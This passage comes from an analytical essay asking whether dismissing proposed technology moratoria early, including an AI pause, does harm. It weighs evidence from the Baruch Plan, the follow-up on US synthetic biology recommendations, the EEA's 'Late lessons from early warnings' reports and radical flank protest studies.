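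In one of these works, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when people seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. People had just seen what the atomic bomb could do, and there was a sense of international crisis. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

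Zaidi and Dafoe argue that radical plans like the Baruch Plan, even when they fail, widen the range of options people can imagine later. There is some evidence for this in a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which revived the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study that preceded the Baruch Plan, and applied it to emerging technologies. They acknowledged that countries would have to give up a lot of sovereignty, but argued that new technologies might need solutions on that scale.

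This shows that a failed plan can influence scholars nearly 80 years later, but that is much less than influencing a government. Hatz selected works that draw on nuclear history, so her review can't show how many failed plans everyone has forgotten. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn about relying on a single case. Nobody knows what people would now propose for AI if the Baruch Plan had never existed.

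The plan is also a poor example of early dismissal, because governments debated it at the United Nations before it failed. If it did widen later debate, that is a reason to consider radical proposals, but it is little evidence of what happens when they are never considered. In 1968, governments agreed on a milder measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues think this was possible because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Changed circumstances may therefore have mattered more than memory of the earlier plan.

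### Whether the milder measures get done

Officials who reject a halt usually promise something else. If they made that promise because of the threat of a halt, they may lose interest in it once the threat has gone.

The best evidence on whether such promises are kept is the Wilson Center's scorecard, which went online in February 2012, 14 months after the bioethics commission reported. None of the commission's 18 recommendations had been fulfilled, and seven had led to no federal activity, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*.

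The commission had wanted initial action on some recommendations within 18 months, a deadline that passed in June 2012. *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reported the next month that 13 of the 17 recommendations then on the scorecard had led to some federal activity, but that the government had not fully carried out any of them. Two of the four with no activity called for risk assessments before anyone released a synthetic organism and for reliable ways to contain and control them. These were the commission's main protections against escaped algae, so it had rejected a moratorium partly because it was relying on work that agencies had not begun.

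The Wilson Center (2016) reported that most of the commission's recommendations remained unfulfilled. Research on risks and on ethical, legal and social questions received at most about 1% of the government's spending on synthetic biology, a far smaller share than in the Human Genome Project or the national nanotechnology programme. The commission's first recommendation was that the government inventory its spending on the field. The Wilson Center did the first such analysis itself and said the government still had no overall picture.

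Agencies did make some progress. The Environmental Protection Agency asked the Wilson Center to hold a workshop on engineered algae in 2012 and used the results in 2015, when it began revising its rules for these algae. It was still working on the revision when the Wilson Center wrote its review. The White House also asked for comments in 2015 on updating the system that divides responsibility for biotechnology among agencies.

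So the milder measures languished, much as they had in Britain after the academies rejected a halt on nanoparticles. It is harder to show that rejecting the moratorium caused this. David Rejeski, who directed the scorecard project, gave a simpler explanation in *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012). He said the commission's report, like many of its type, had come with no mechanism for tracking progress. If most advisory reports are neglected in this way, the synthetic biology recommendations might have done just as badly even if the commission had first spent months studying a moratorium.

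Separating the two explanations would require comparing the commission's recommendations with those of similar panels that took a halt more seriously, and the scorecard had no such comparison group. The number of recommendations with no activity fell from seven to four in the five months after the scorecard went online, which is a small hint that agencies respond to outside pressure. But the Wilson Center also invited people to submit examples of relevant work, so it may have just learned about activity it had missed.

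A halt that can't end until officials write new rules should create urgency, since scientists who want to resume work will press for those rules. But officials may be in no hurry. The evidence from the two American halts on gain-of-function research is mixed. Officials eventually adopted a review process under the first but missed their deadline under the second.

### Whether stopping becomes too expensive

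Synthetic biology grew while the recommendations were pending. The Wilson Center counted 68 products on or near the market in 2012 and 108 in 2014, an increase of 59%. Users could suggest additions to the list, so some of the growth may reflect better counting. The number of products is also a poor measure of how disruptive stopping would be, which depends on how many people earn a living from the products and how easily customers could switch to something else.

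Political spending is a more direct sign of entrenchment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes several new American super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, whose founders want to elect legislators who are inclined not to regulate AI. They are copying a method the cryptocurrency industry used successfully. An industry large enough to do this can make a later halt much harder to pass than an early one.

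But a technology becomes entrenched because its use continues, whether or not officials considered stopping it. If the British government had spent a year studying the 2023 proposal for an AI pause before rejecting it, AI companies would have grown just as they did. Early dismissal leads to entrenchment only where a fair hearing would have produced a halt or tighter limits, and those cases are hard to identify.

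The fullest account of the harm caused by delay is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes about hazards that governments were slow to control. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies. The consequences included hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second added 20 more, including leaded petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT.

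These cases show that governments can ignore correct warnings for a long time, causing great harm. But they don't show how often warnings are correct, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real. If scientists issued 100 warnings, governments ignored them all, and ten proved correct, a book about those ten would give the impression that every ignored warning was correct.

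According to edie, the 2001 team looked for cases in which precautions later proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include. It suggested the Millennium Bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea as possibilities for later study. In its introduction to the second volume, the European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and said that filling it was one reason for writing another report.

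The chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) looked at 88 cases that people had called false alarms and found that only four, about 5%, clearly were. It concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced", in a passage quoted by The Nature Institute. An announcement on PreventionWeb said that a precautionary approach was "nearly always beneficial".

The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 88 cases came from claims about false alarms, not from a random sample of warnings. The agency defined a false positive as a precautionary regulation that later proved unnecessary, which excludes baseless alarms that governments ignored and alarms that scientists still dispute. Finding only four false positives among the 88 cases is decent evidence that people who complain about false alarms often choose bad examples. It is much weaker evidence that warnings about new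 technologies are usually right, and it doesn't measure what the precautions cost.

The two volumes are mostly about governments that responded slowly to warnings, a broader problem than early dismissal. A government could have carefully considered an asbestos ban in 1930, rejected it for reasons that seemed good at the time, and then been just as slow to change its mind.

Entrenchment doesn't always prevent a ban either. The EU banned titanium dioxide, a long-established whitener, from food. That was probably easier than stopping AI would be, because sweets can be made without a whitener.

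### Whether a rejected demand helps milder ones

Campaigners sometimes hope that an extreme demand will make a moderate one look sensible. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and it can also hurt moderates, because extremists may discredit the whole movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the second experiment, participants read about an invented climate group. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Separately, the group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate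 group and rated their support for it. The average ratings, on a 100-point scale, were:

| First group's aim | First group marched peacefully | First group damaged property |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End fossil fuel use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by about four points. Whether its aims were radical made a difference of about half a point, which could easily be chance. The first experiment, on animal rights, gave a similar result. Radical aims made people identify slightly more with the moderate group but not support it more.

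People who propose a moratorium mostly write letters, sign statements and draft bills, so their aim is radical but their tactics are peaceful. In an experiment by Simpson and colleagues, that combination raised support for the moderates from 68.4 to 70.2, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect in an experiment of this size. The researchers suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. They caution that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in real life.

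A study of a real protest found a similar result for tactics. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted a ban on new oil and gas licences, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

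The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, and a UN climate summit took place in the same fortnight. Social Change Lab, the research group behind the survey, said in an early report that the summit probably explained a general rise in support for climate policies. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of those policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive, although that result may be due to chance. A moderate organisation can therefore become more popular without its policies gaining support.

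Other experiments are less encouraging. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with 485 and 455 participants. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. They found that disruptive protest put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement.

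The best evidence on whether the effect lasts is from Germany. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches. They compared how these attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with how they changed after similar amounts of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

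The short-run effect on readers depended on their politics. In comments at left-leaning outlets, ten more articles about Last Generation in the previous month raised the odds of a more favourable attitude to Fridays for Future by 7%, whereas ten more about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. At right-leaning outlets, ten more articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5%, and ten more about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%. News articles at both kinds of outlet became relatively more favourable after coverage of Last Generation, but mainly because they became less favourable after repeated coverage of Fridays for Future.

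Mayrhofer and colleagues found no lasting benefit. In left-leaning comments, every 100 articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favourable attitude by 7%, half as much as 100 articles about Fridays for Future. People who write comments are not typical readers, and other events could have influenced their attitudes. But policy often takes years to change, so a benefit that disappears after a few months may not help much.

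A radical group can also get what it asked for while remaining unpopular. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in 2025 and claimed victory because the Labour government had adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found that newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the group. Yet in a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Labour had supported the ban while in opposition, and Berglund and colleagues concluded that nobody can say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

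Opponents can also use a radical group against moderates. A Conservative minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" to attack its policy on licences. Similarly, the Speaker of the House answered Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown by rejecting a moratorium. A radical proposal can make another proposal look moderate only if people can tell the two apart.

Where the flank effect is real, it comes from the demand, not from its dismissal. Officials who consider a moratorium for six months and then reject it give people more time to compare it with the alternatives than officials who reject it in a sentence. If officials leave it out of the debate, many people will never hear of it, so it can't make milder rules look reasonable to them. Campaigners who call for a moratorium mainly to win milder rules therefore still have a reason to ask for a proper hearing.

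According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters prefer required safeguards on AI both to no regulation and to a ban. The ban may make safeguards look like a sensible compromise, or voters may just like safeguards. A pollster could test whether the ban has this effect by offering it to a random half of respondents and comparing how many in each half choose safeguards over no regulation.
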